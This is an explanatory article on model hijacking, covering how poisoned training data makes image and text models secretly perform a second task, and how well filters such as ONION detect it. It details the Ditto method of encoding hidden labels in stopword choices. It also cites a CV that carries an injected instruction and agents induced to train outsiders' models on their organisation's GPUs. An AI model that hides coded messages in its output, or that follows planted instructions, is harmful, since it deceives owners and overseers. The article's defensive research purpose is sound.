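# Detecting and defending against model hijacking in language systems: what existing defences cover and what they miss

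## What model hijacking is and why ordinary testing does not reveal it

Model hijacking is an attack that makes a machine-learning model secretly perform a second task while it goes on doing the job its owner built it for about as well as before. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced the attack for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In one experiment, a model that sorted photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle also read handwritten digits for the attacker, and got 99% of them right. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to models that translate and summarise text.

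The victim model is the model under attack. Its original task is the one its owner trained it to do, and the hijacking task is the one the attacker wants it to do.

### How a model picks up a second task

A neural network stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers to a set of examples come close to the correct ones. When the trained network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. Many organisations only fine-tune networks, which means they take one that somebody else has trained and train it a little further on a smaller dataset of their own.

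All of this depends on outsiders, who may supply the data, the computing power or the starting model. Salem and colleagues' attacker only needs to slip some examples, called poisoned examples, into the victim's training data. The attacker does not have to know anything about the victim model's design.

The attack starts with a code. The attacker pairs each class of the hijacking task with a class of the original task, and the pairing can be arbitrary: the digit 0 might share a label with airplanes and the digit 1 with automobiles. A pile of handwritten digits in a collection of photographs would look odd, so the attacker next disguises them with a separate network, the Camouflager. It takes a harmless picture *x_o* and a digit *x_h* and produces a blended picture *x_c*. Its training minimises

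‖*x_c* − *x_o*‖ + ‖*F*(*x_c*) − *F*(*x_h*)‖

where *F* is an off-the-shelf network that turns a picture into a list of features. The first term keeps the blend looking like the harmless picture, and the second keeps its features close to those of the digit. The owner then trains on the mixture of real and poisoned examples. Once the model is in service, the attacker disguises a fresh digit in the same way, submits it, receives the answer "automobile" and reads it as 1.

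Salem and colleagues set four requirements for a successful hijack:

1. The victim model performs its original task as well as a clean model would, or better.
2. The poisoned examples carry a disguise that makes them resemble the owner's data.
3. The victim model answers disguised inputs correctly for the hijacking task.
4. It answers undisguised inputs from the hijacking task more or less at random.

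Two measurements cover the first and third. Utility is the victim model's performance on ordinary test data for its original task, and the attack success rate is its accuracy on the hijacking task. On CIFAR-10, the photograph collection in the example above, the hijacked model's utility was 89.2%, half a percentage point below a clean model's. For a model that classifies celebrity faces, utility rose by 1.2 points after the hijack, perhaps because the extra data reduced overfitting. Both hijacked models classified about 99% of the disguised digits correctly, but only around 10% of plain digits, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

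Those were easy pairings. When the researchers hid the celebrity-face task inside the CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate was 73.7% and utility fell by 3.8 points. The attack also used a lot of poisoned data. In the easy case, 10,000 disguised digits, about 17% of the training set, were enough. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses far less. The attacker publishes a small synthetic dataset for other people to fine-tune on, and fifty images per class are enough to plant a ten-class task with a success rate above 96%.

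The later attacks keep the first and third requirements, but whether the second and fourth apply depends on the attacker's position. An attacker who runs the training has nobody to hide the poisoned examples from, so the second does not apply. The fourth does not apply to Si and colleagues' text attack because it works on unmodified inputs.

### What the owner stands to lose

Salem and colleagues name two harms, one of which concerns accountability. If an attacker makes a public model provide an illegal or unethical service, that service runs under the owner's name. For example, an attacker could turn a benign image classifier into a face recogniser for pornographic films, or into a classifier that sorts people by sexuality from their facial attributes. Si and colleagues imagine an attacker using a translation model that secretly grades the toxicity of messages to run a public competition.

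The other harm is parasitic computing, in which the owner pays to keep the model running and the attacker uses it for free. Salem and colleagues put the cost of hosting a model with Google in Europe at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. This is a small loss, and *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) calls accountability the main threat.

The theft matters more when a model has access to expensive machines. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes outsiders who induce an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to train their own models on its organisation's graphics processors. The harm is the same, but the attacker makes a request instead of tampering with the agent's training.

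### How hijacking differs from neighbouring attacks

Several attacks resemble this one, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who needs access to what, and when.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When | Effect on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hijacking | A way to add training examples, or control of the training | Before or during training | Little or none |
| Data poisoning | A way to add training examples | Before or during training | Accuracy falls |
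| Backdoor | A way to add training examples, or control of the training | Before or during training | Little or none until a trigger appears |
| Adversarial reprogramming | The ability to submit inputs, often with knowledge of the weights | After training | None |
| Prompt injection | A way to get text in front of the model | During use | Diverted while the model processes that text |

"Data poisoning" can mean either a technique, tampering with a model's training data, or an attack that uses this technique to ruin the model, for instance by mislabelling examples. An owner who tests a model ruined this way has a fair chance of noticing. A hijacker uses the same technique but tries to keep the model's accuracy unchanged.

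A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture or a particular word in a sentence. In the classic version, every input with the trigger gets one label that the attacker chose in advance. Salem and colleagues argue that this is a special case of a hijack, in which the hijacking task is to give triggered inputs that label. Other hijacking tasks can have many possible answers, and the model has to work out which one fits each input. Shi and colleagues say their own attack is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and does not set out to cause errors. The two positions are compatible, since a backdoor is a hijack with a very small task and many hijacks are not backdoors.

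A method that caught every hijack would also catch backdoors, but the reverse does not hold. Many backdoor defences look for a trigger, or for inputs that all produce the same answer, and a hijack may have neither. Success against backdoors is therefore weak evidence of success against hijacking. These conclusions are inferences that the papers did not test.

Adversarial reprogramming changes a model's input without retraining the model. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) placed a small picture in the middle of a larger one and filled the border with a pattern computed from the target model's weights. These borders made six ordinary photograph classifiers count squares or read handwritten digits, with 95 to 98% accuracy on the digits. According to Salem and colleagues, reprogramming differs from model hijacking in that the attacker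 must know the model and all the reprogrammed inputs share one pattern, which the model's owner can block after discovering it.

The first distinction needs qualifying, because *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) showed how to reprogram text classifiers using only the victim model's vocabulary and the labels it returns. Timing is the more reliable distinction, though *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) uses the name model hijacking for an attack that needs no access to training.

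Prompt injection needs the least access. The attacker writes text that a language model will later read and treat as an instruction. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant never accesses the system, and the model's weights don't change.

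The vocabulary is not settled, so a paper that uses the word "hijacking" may be about a different attack. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) calls an agent hijacked when content it reads during its work leads it outside its assigned task, which is prompt injection. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) is about a trigger that works without any poisoned examples. Model hijacking can also be missing from general references. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, has index entries for data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and prompt injection but none for model hijacking. An organisation using that index as a checklist would not find the attack by name.

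### Why a good test score proves so little

The usual way to accept a new model is to test it on examples of the original task that were kept out of training and have known answers. This measures the model's utility, which the hijacker has taken care to preserve.

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CAMH*, put a number on this. Their attacker controls the whole training process, either as a contractor who trains models for a client or as someone who uploads ready-made models to a public marketplace. The attacker trains the model on both tasks at once, adding a fixed pattern of noise to the hijacking inputs. An extra layer translates the model's raw output scores into answers for the hijacking task, and the attacker keeps that layer private, so the client never receives it. He and colleagues judge the disguise by the camouflage ratio:

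camouflage ratio = accuracy of the hijacked model on the original task ÷ accuracy of a clean model on the same task

A ratio of 100% means that the hijacked model is as accurate on the owner's task as the clean model. Across the image datasets that He and colleagues used, the ratio was about 98% or higher. In one experiment, a classifier of German traffic signs also read house numbers from street photographs, and the ratio was 99.49%. The clean model got 92.7% of the signs right, so the hijacked one got roughly 92.2% right. On the house numbers, the hijacked model reached 94% of the accuracy of a model trained only for that task. He and colleagues remark that a high ratio makes it easier for a hijacked model to pass a client's accuracy criteria.

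Even a careful owner probably could not notice a difference of half a point. With 10,000 test images, chance in the selection of images alone moves a score near 92% by about 0.3 points either way. A bigger obstacle is that the owner normally has no clean version of the model, so they cannot calculate the ratio and have only a single score that looks fine. In some of He and colleagues' experiments, and for Salem and colleagues' face classifier, the ratio was above 100%, meaning the hijacked model was more accurate than the clean one. An owner who had both models and rejected the less accurate one would have rejected the clean model.

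Other image attacks also reduce utility only slightly. Shi and colleagues' hijacked models stayed within 1.52 points of clean ones, and they conclude that victims cannot detect the hijack from utility. Zhang and colleagues hid text classification inside image classifiers, which lost less than two points. But an owner who knew what score to expect might well notice the 3.8-point loss in Salem and colleagues' harder pairing. The direct evidence for text models is more limited and comes from Si and colleagues, whose attack also left utility largely intact.

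Adding more tests of the same kind does not help, because none of them contains the hijacking task. Even an owner who suspected a hidden digit reader and tested the model on plain digits would be reassured, because under the fourth requirement the model would answer them at random. *SIR* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that operate a computer. In most runs where injected instructions achieved the attacker's goal, the agent also finished the user's task, so a finished task was no evidence of a clean run.

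### Where else a defender can look

A defender therefore needs some other signal, and a way to judge how good that signal is. The two standard measures are the true positive rate, which is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. The two rates need to be considered together. For example, suppose a marketplace has 10,000 models, ten of them hijacked. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag nine hijacked models and about a hundred clean ones, and someone would have to separate them.

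There are five places to look for a signal:

- The training data, where poisoned examples may differ from the rest.
- The weights, which training on a second task changes.
- The model's behaviour, which a defender can probe before release with inputs chosen to bring out something hidden.
- Live traffic, because the attacker has to send queries and collect the answers.
- The model's origin: who made it, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since.

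The defender's options depend on how the attacker got in. An owner who fine-tunes on a stranger's dataset, as in Shi and colleagues' scenario, has the poisoned examples and can inspect them. A company that downloads a model built with He and colleagues' method never receives the hijacking data, so it cannot filter it, but it does have the model's weights. A customer who uses a model only through a paid interface usually has neither the data nor the weights, and can examine only the model's behaviour and whatever the provider discloses about its origin.

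## How a text model can hide a second task in ordinary words

The best-documented hijack of a text-generating model is Ditto, an attack on translation and summarisation models by Si and colleagues. It adds a hidden classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the answer is encoded in the small grammatical words of the output. (*DITTO* (2025) is an unrelated method for forging the watermarks that mark text as machine-written.) A defence against Ditto needs some trace to work with, so it helps to identify what each step of the attack leaves behind.

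A second task is harder to hide in text than in images. Salem and colleagues' attack could alter an image slightly without anyone noticing, but changing one word can change what a sentence means. A translation model also has no fixed classes for the attacker to pair with the classes of the hidden task. Ditto avoids both problems by leaving the inputs unchanged and altering the outputs. An English sentence has many acceptable German translations, so the attacker can encode a label in the choice of words, with one choice meaning "positive" and another meaning "negative".

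The attacker needs a way to poison the training data and access to a public model, such as Google Translate, that does the same job as the victim model.

### Writing the poisoned examples

Suppose the victim model translates English into German, and the hijacking task is to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker takes labelled sentences from SST-2, a public collection of such reviews, and puts each one through Google Translate. So far the pairs are harmless, since each is a real English sentence with a decent translation. The only trace is that the translation dataset would now contain tens of thousands of sentences about films, which an owner who gathers text from the web might not find odd.

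The attacker then chooses the code words, called indicator tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text.) Si and colleagues used stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "but". A standard German list has 232 of them, which the attacker divides at random into two sets of 116, one for each label. A defender cannot blacklist these words, because clean German text needs all of them.

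The third step is to edit each translation until it contains more words from the right set. For this the attacker uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks. The attacker either blanks out a word or opens a new blank between two words, collects the candidates that the network proposes, and scores each resulting sentence:

*S* = *S_sem* + *S_hij*

*S_sem* is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the edited sentence and the original translation. It is close to 1 when the two have nearly the same meaning. *S_hij* is the number of indicator tokens for the right label divided by the number of tokens in the sentence. The procedure keeps the version with the highest score and moves on to the next position. One pass through the sentence is a round. Si and colleagues ran five rounds on SST-2, ten on datasets with longer sentences and 25 on full-length film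 reviews.

In a ten-word sentence, swapping one ordinary word for an indicator raises *S_hij* by 0.1, so the swap improves the score as long as it lowers similarity by less than 0.1. The score does not measure grammar, which affects the edits only through the candidates that the masked model offers. The attack therefore edits heavily, and after five rounds it had modified 54.74% of the tokens in the SST-2 translations.

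Ditto's edits often leave visible errors. Google translated the English fragment "the part where nothing's happening" into the natural German "der Teil, wo nichts passiert". Ditto changed this to "den Teil, indem dort wieder nichts wird", roughly "the part, in that there again nothing becomes". In an English summary, "who becomes his slave" became "whom becomes an slave". The edits alter short sentences most. The average similarity between unedited and edited translations was 0.544 for SST-2, whose sentences average about nine words, and 0.936 for a news collection whose texts average about 38.

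Si and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts as a limitation, but argue that typos and bad grammar are so common in web text that an owner is unlikely to react. They also plotted 1,000 plain and 1,000 edited sentences from each of three datasets on a two-dimensional map, where the two kinds mixed together. This is weak evidence of concealment, because such a map discards most of the information in a sentence's representation, and a purpose-built detector might still separate two groups that overlap on it. The one detector they tried, a filter called ONION, did badly.

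Defenders should not rely on the bad grammar. It comes from a simple search that keeps only the best sentence at each step, and Si and colleagues suggest that keeping several candidates would give cleaner text. A current language model could probably rewrite a translation to favour certain stopwords without making any mistakes, although this is an inference that they did not test.

### Reading the answer

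The owner fine-tunes the model on the mixture of real and poisoned pairs and puts it into service. To use it, the attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified sentence, which makes this a triggerless hijack. They take the translation that comes back, pick out its stopwords, and add up a weight for each one:

*F_w* = 1 − count(*w*) / total

Here count(*w*) is the number of times the stopword *w* occurs in the public model's plain translations, and the total is the number of occurrences of all stopwords in them. The answer is the label whose set has the larger sum.

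An invented example, in English for convenience, shows the calculation. Suppose the attacker has hijacked a summariser, and the plain summaries contained 100,000 stopwords. The attacker submits a film review and receives the summary "While the plot wanders, its second half rewards the patience of an audience."

| Stopword | Set | Count in the plain summaries | Weight | Times in the output | Contribution |
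|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| while | positive | 300 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.997 |
| its | positive | 1,200 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.988 |
| an | positive | 1,500 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.985 |
| the | negative | 12,000 | 0.880 | 2 | 1.760 |
| of | negative | 6,000 | 0.940 | 1 | 0.940 |

The positive set totals 2.970 and the negative set 2.700, so the attacker reads the review as positive. A plain count would have tied at three each. The weights can do little more than break such ties, since even a word that makes up 12% of all stopwords has a weight of 0.88. With one more "the" in the sentence, the negative set would have had the higher total.

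This step leaves a defender very little to detect. The query is a normal sentence, and the arithmetic happens on the attacker's own computer. The output above looks ordinary, and no single word in it reveals the code. The remaining trace is a statistical pattern across many outputs, in which the mix of stopwords shifts with the sentiment of the input. A defender could in principle look for this pattern, but would first have to guess that the inputs should be sorted by sentiment.

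### How well it works

Si and colleagues tested four kinds of victim model. In the table, BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation, and ROUGE-1 scores a summary by the single words it shares with a reference summary. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate model trained only on the hijacking task.

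| Original task and model | Hijacking task | Utility, clean → hijacked | Attack success rate | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BART | SST-2, sentiment of film-review sentences | BLEU 28.47 → 28.16 | 84.63% | 94.38% |
| Translation, BART | TweetEval, sentiment of tweets in three classes | BLEU 28.47 → 28.52 | 55.34% | 69.14% |
| Translation, BART | AGnews, topic of news articles in four classes | BLEU 28.47 → 29.01 | 93.30% | 95.10% |
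| Translation, BART | QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | BLEU 28.47 → 28.79 | 82.26% | 92.00% |
| Summarisation, BART | SST-2 | ROUGE-1 40.39 → 40.47 | 89.68% | 94.38% |
| Summarisation, BART | IMDB, sentiment of full film reviews | ROUGE-1 40.39 → 40.40 | 92.66% | 95.49% |
| Language modelling, GPT-2 | SST-2 | Perplexity 12.66 → 14.05 | 67.48% | 94.38% |
| News classification, BERT | SST-2 | Accuracy 94.59% → 94.54% | 91.28% | 92.32% |

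For translation and summarisation, an acceptance test on the original task would be useless. The largest loss is 0.31 BLEU points, and three of the four hijacked translators scored higher than the clean one. The attacker does pay something on their own side, because the hidden classifier is always worse than a dedicated one. The tweet classifier is the poorest of the translation group, though 55.34% is still well above the 33% that guessing among three classes would give. (The introduction to Si and colleagues' paper has slightly different success rates for summarisation, 89.79% and 92.44%. The table uses the ones from their results.)

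The attack worked less well on language modelling, in which the model continues a text. Only about two thirds of the answers to the hidden task were right, where guessing would get half, and perplexity rose by 11%, which an owner who knew what figure to expect might notice. Si and colleagues' explanation is that a continuation is much less constrained by its input than a translation, so the indicators appear less reliably. The poisoned texts were also cruder. One continued "the greatest musicians" with a passage that included "but those once being the Very same who has".

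The news classifier differs because it outputs a label, with no words in which to hide a second task. Si and colleagues paired the two tasks' labels, as in the image attack, and left the text undisguised, so a poisoned example was a sentence from a film review labelled with a news topic. If they used all 63,450 SST-2 sentences beside the 120,000 news articles, about a third of the training set was poisoned, and anyone who read a few dozen training examples would have noticed. High success against this model is therefore little evidence of how well the attack hides.

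Si and colleagues hid three tasks, SST-2, TweetEval and AGnews, in the same translation model, and each worked about as well as it did when hidden alone. Finding one hidden task in a model therefore doesn't rule out others.

In the other experiment, Si and colleagues imagined two attackers who use the same stopword sets with opposite meanings, one for SST-2 and one for IMDB. The two codes hardly interfered with each other, even though both tasks are about the sentiment of film reviews. Success was 88.65% and 77.84%, against 89.68% and 80.47% when the codes agreed. It fell to 49.30%, about chance level, only when both attackers used SST-2. Si and colleagues conclude that the model can tell the datasets apart and keeps a separate code for each.

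Ditto has no trigger word, but this result suggests that the type of text serves a similar purpose. If so, a defender who probes a hijacked translator with news reports might never see the code for film reviews, however many they try.

### The trade-off between success and quality

Utility covers only the owner's kind of text. To check the attacker's own inputs, Si and colleagues measured output stealthiness, which for translation is the BLEU score on those inputs with Google's translations as the reference. They then varied the number of editing rounds for the SST-2 hijack:

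| Editing rounds | Tokens modified in the poisoned translations | Attack success rate | Output stealthiness (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.31% | 52.98% | 41.88 |
| 3 | 49.17% | 74.20% | 35.83 |
| 5 | 54.74% | 84.63% | 28.34 |
| 7 | 55.73% | 88.88% | 21.68 |
| 10 | 55.12% | 88.76% | 14.88 |

A clean model scores 28.41 on the same sentences. More editing makes the code easier to read but the translations worse. After ten rounds, the translations score about half what a clean model's would. Utility, the score on the ordinary test, stayed between 28.13 and 28.31 for all five versions, so that test would not have detected any of them.

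An attacker has to accept poor translations to get the most reliable answers, but this trade-off gives the defender only limited help. An attacker who stops at five rounds gets 84.63% success with a stealthiness score almost identical to a clean model's, and going on to seven rounds raises success by only about four points.

BLEU is also a coarse measure. After one round, the hijacked model scored far above the clean one, most likely because its poisoned examples were lightly edited Google translations and the reference translations also came from Google. Training on these examples pulls the model's phrasing towards Google's while the edits pull it away, and at five rounds the two effects seem to cancel out. A hijacked model can then match a clean one on BLEU and still make different kinds of mistakes. Counting grammatical errors might distinguish the two models, but Si and colleagues did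 not try this.

The score moved in both directions on the other hijacking tasks. For tweets it fell from 36.31 to 30.95, a drop a defender could notice. For news articles it rose from 18.40 to 34.66, so by this measure the hijacked model translated the attacker's inputs much better than the clean model did. Si and colleagues attribute the rise to the poisoned data, which exposed the model to longer texts and new vocabulary. To measure these changes, a defender needs text like the attacker's as well as the clean score, which owners usually lack.

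The attacker can also vary the number and type of words that encode each label. Ten stopwords per label worked as well as 116, with 85.89% success, and Si and colleagues recommend about ten because this avoids rare words that might stand out. A single stopword per label failed, with 49.54% success, because the most common words appear in most sentences anyway. Using common verbs instead of stopwords gave 82.68% success, and common nouns gave 77.64%. A monitor that checked only stopwords would miss the verb and noun versions.

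### How much poisoned data it takes

Si and colleagues give the share of poisoned examples in the translation experiment as 0.0139%, but the correct figure is about 1.4%. The attacker added 63,450 examples to a training set of 4,548,885, a ratio of 0.0139, or 1.39%. Someone apparently put a percent sign after the ratio without multiplying by 100. As a share of the combined dataset, the figure is 1.38%.

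The same slip affects the smaller doses they tried:

| Poisoned examples | Printed rate | Corrected rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,450 | 0.0139% | 1.4% | 84.63% |
| 31,725 | 0.00697% | 0.70% | 75.80% |
| 15,863 | 0.00349% | 0.35% | 61.35% |
| 6,345 | 0.00139% | 0.14% | 52.87% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack did not really work, since random guessing could easily match its 52.87% accuracy on the 872 test sentences. Planting three tasks at once took about 4.8% of the combined data if the attacker used all three datasets in full, though Si and colleagues report "less than 1%". They give no poisoning rates for summarisation, but its training set is much smaller, at 287,113 articles. Using the full hijacking datasets there would have made the poisoned share about 18% for SST-2 and 8% for IMDB.

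The correction makes a simple inspection more promising for a defender. Suppose an owner draws 500 training pairs at random and has a German speaker read them. At the printed rate, there is roughly a 7% chance that the sample contains any poisoned pairs. At the true rate, it contains about seven on average, though the reader would still have to recognise them among the ordinary errors of a web dataset.

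The experiment does not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Si and colleagues kept the clean data fixed and varied only the amount of poisoned data, so the share and the number changed together. An organisation that fine-tunes on 50,000 examples cannot tell from these results whether a few thousand poisoned ones would be enough to hijack its model.

### What the results leave unknown about current models

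BART, GPT-2 and BERT date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than the models organisations now deploy. The experiments give mixed hints about how well the attack would work on those models. When Si and colleagues replaced the base version of BART with the large version, attack success on SST-2 rose from 84.63% to 92.20%, and they expect it to rise further with bigger models. They give no score for a clean large model, so the effect of the hijacking on utility is unknown. The weakest result, however, came from GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots than BART is.

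These tests did not cover several features of current systems. A chatbot goes through further training on human preferences, which might remove the code or leave it intact. It usually picks its words with some randomness, whereas the hijacked translator always picked the most likely next token. It also writes longer answers, which would give the attacker more stopwords to count. Each of these differences could help or hinder the attack, and only experiments would show which.

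*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, including Si and colleagues' Ditto paper. It found that 34 of them generalised at least in part from the models they had tested to others without enough evidence, but it gives only totals, so we can't tell whether the Ditto paper is one of the 34. Evertz and colleagues also ran the same set of prompt-based attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. If results differ that much between versions of a single model, a figure for BART is a poor guide to results on a model hundreds of times its size.

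No independent replication of Ditto seems to have appeared, on current models or on the original ones. Later hijacking research took other directions. Zhang and colleagues hid text tasks in image classifiers, and Ghorbel and colleagues removed the need for access to training. He and colleagues discuss Ditto but propose a different method. They object, among other things, that the hijacking task in earlier attacks cannot have more classes than the original task. This limit applies to the news classifier, where each hijacking label must borrow a different original label, but it does not obviously apply to a translator, because the attacker can keep dividing 232 stopwords into more sets until the sets become too small to work.

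The nearest evidence from newer models concerns a different attack, in which a model leaks a secret from the prompt through its choice of words. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with eight billion parameters to do this, and in the best case recovered all 32 bits of the secret 87% of the time. So models of that size can learn to carry a code in readable text. But one version of the Llama model lost 11.3% of its score on two general benchmarks, a far larger drop than any Si and colleagues found in a hijacked translator.

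## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data

An owner who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples before training begins. If the filter catches enough of them, the model never learns the hidden task, and the owner doesn't need to know what that task was. Filtering can't stop attacks that use no poisoned data, such as the one by Ghorbel and colleagues. Ditto's poisoned examples seem easier to filter out, because its edits leave clumsy German behind. Si and colleagues tested Ditto against one filter, ONION, and concluded that the attack can get past it. Their results support this for translation, but less clearly for summarisation.

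### How ONION finds a planted word

Text backdoors often use a trigger that does not belong in the sentence, such as "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie". Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed finding such words by deleting them. Their filter uses a language model, GPT-2, to calculate the sentence's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. It then deletes each word in turn, recalculates, and gives that word a suspicion score:

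*f_i* = *p_0* − *p_i*

Here *p_0* is the perplexity of the whole sentence and *p_i* is the perplexity without word *i*. If the sentence reads much more fluently without word *i*, the score is large and positive. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold. The defender sets this threshold as low as possible without hurting the model's accuracy on normal text.

Qi and colleagues mostly used ONION to clean the inputs of models that already had a backdoor. This reduced attack success by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal text by about one point. The defence depended on finding the trigger. In an experiment with a rare-word trigger in film reviews, the attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger and 100% of the time when it didn't.

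They also tried ONION on training data, which is closer to what an owner facing Ditto would do. For a BERT classifier, the attack's success rate with a rare-word trigger fell from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the rate fell by only three percentage points, because ONION deleted some of the sentence's words and the rest still triggered the attack.

Other backdoors cause similar problems for ONION. *BadPre* (2021) put two trigger words side by side, and ONION usually removed only one, perhaps because the sentence still reads badly with either word gone. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested ONION on sequence-to-sequence models, which include translators, and it missed far more poisoned examples than it caught. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) covers backdoors in large language models, and its results varied by attack. After filtering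 on a news dataset, one attack succeeded 26 to 50% of the time, depending on the model, while another still succeeded every time.

Ditto should be even harder to detect with a method that deletes one word at a time, because Ditto makes many edits and uses common words as its indicator tokens.

### The test on Ditto

Si and colleagues adapted ONION to flag whole outputs instead of deleting words. They scored each word by the change in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity), and say that they averaged the scores in each output and compared the average with a threshold. (*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) scores whole examples differently, treating a large change in perplexity after a deletion as the sign of poison.) Si and colleagues ran their filter on 1,000 clean German translations from the owner's dataset and 1,000 poisoned ones made from film reviews.

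In the table, the two percentage columns after the threshold are their results. The other columns come from applying those rates to the full training set of 4,548,885 clean and 63,450 poisoned pairs.

| Threshold | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs left | Poisoned share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 97.1% | 94.8% | 1,840 | 237,000 | 0.77% |
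| −0.12 | 94.9% | 88.6% | 3,240 | 519,000 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 84.9% | 72.3% | 9,580 | 1,260,000 | 0.75% |
| 0.066 | 77.2% | 51.1% | 14,470 | 2,224,000 | 0.65% |

No threshold separates poisoned examples from clean ones well. The lowest threshold catches nearly all the poisoned examples, but only by flagging nearly everything, and the highest still flags half the clean data.

Part of the problem may be that the test flagged any translation with even one word scoring above 0.066. This is an inference from the printed figures, as Si and colleagues do not describe such a rule. In a separate count of single words, only 736 words in the 1,000 clean translations, about 3% of the total, scored above 0.066, and about half of all words scored below −0.27. With scores like these, half the translations could hardly have averaged above 0.066, yet the filter flagged 51.1% of them. If one word above 0.066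 was enough, a translation of 24 words, roughly the average length here, would have about a 52% chance of being flagged.

If the inference is right, the rule penalised long sentences because they have more chances to contain an odd word. The poisoned translations came from review fragments averaging only nine words, yet they had about 2.1 suspicious words each, against 0.7 for the clean ones. A score based on the share of suspicious words might do better. However, some of the difference in counts may come from length alone, since deleting one word disturbs a short sentence more than a long one.

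Deleting single words with ONION, as Qi and colleagues intended, did not solve the problem either. At the highest threshold, about 71% of the indicator tokens stayed in the poisoned translations.

The filter did better on summaries. At the highest threshold, it flagged 88.2% of the poisoned summaries and 39.7% of the clean ones. (The paper's table swaps the column labels, but its text makes the meaning clear.) At the next lower threshold, it flagged every poisoned summary and 50.6% of the clean ones. On the full set of 287,113 articles, that threshold would leave about 142,000 clean examples. If the filter missed none in a sample of 1,000, it would probably miss fewer than 75 of the 25,000 poisoned examples that the attacker could make from the whole review dataset. An owner who could spare half the articles might well prevent this hijack, but Si and colleagues did not test this by training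 a model on the filtered data.

### What is left after filtering

For translation, the highest threshold would remove about 49,000 poisoned pairs and 2.3 million clean ones. The filter would barely help a human reviewer, because about one in 48 flagged pairs would be poisoned, compared with one in 73 in the unfiltered data.

An owner could skip the review and throw away everything the filter flags. This would leave over two million clean pairs, perhaps enough for a decent translator, but also about 14,500 poisoned ones. In Si and colleagues' experiments with fewer poisoned pairs, 15,863 gave the attacker 61% success and 31,725 gave 76%. The leftover poisoned pairs are close in number to the smaller set, but they make up about as much of the data as the larger set did, because the filter has also removed half the clean pairs. Success after filtering might therefore be between 61% and 76%,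 compared with 85% before. This rough estimate assumes that the surviving poisoned pairs are as effective as the rest. They may be weaker, since a translation with fewer edits is more likely to pass the filter and also carries less of the code.

The lowest threshold leaves only 1,840 poisoned pairs, far fewer than the 6,345 that were too few for the attack to work in Si and colleagues' experiment. But it also removes 95% of the clean data, so the poisoned share is 0.77%, the highest in the table. This threshold stops the attack if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but if success depends on their share, the filter achieves little at any threshold.

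### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In the largest study of this question, which tested backdoors, success depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Adding 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples showed the same pattern.

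If 250 examples were enough for Ditto, a filter would have to catch 99.6% of the poisoned pairs to get below that number. But a hijacking task probably needs many more examples. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, every poisoned document trains the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hijack adds what *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) describes as an entirely different task. A translation model hijacked with Ditto has to classify the sentiment of new sentences and shift its choice among more than 200 stopwords to match, and each poisoned example contains only a few of those words. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

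The results from actual hijacks fit this explanation. Ditto was at chance level with 6,345 examples. Zhang and colleagues hid a task that predicts a review's star rating inside an image classifier, and found that 5,000 poisoned images were enough and that adding more did not help. They judged 2,500 too few because the success rate was below 60%, though that could still be far better than guessing among five ratings.

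An attack doesn't always need thousands of examples, however. Shi and colleagues' image attack needed only fifty per class. A large language model that can already judge sentiment might also need few examples, because it would only have to learn the code. No experiment has tested this with Ditto.

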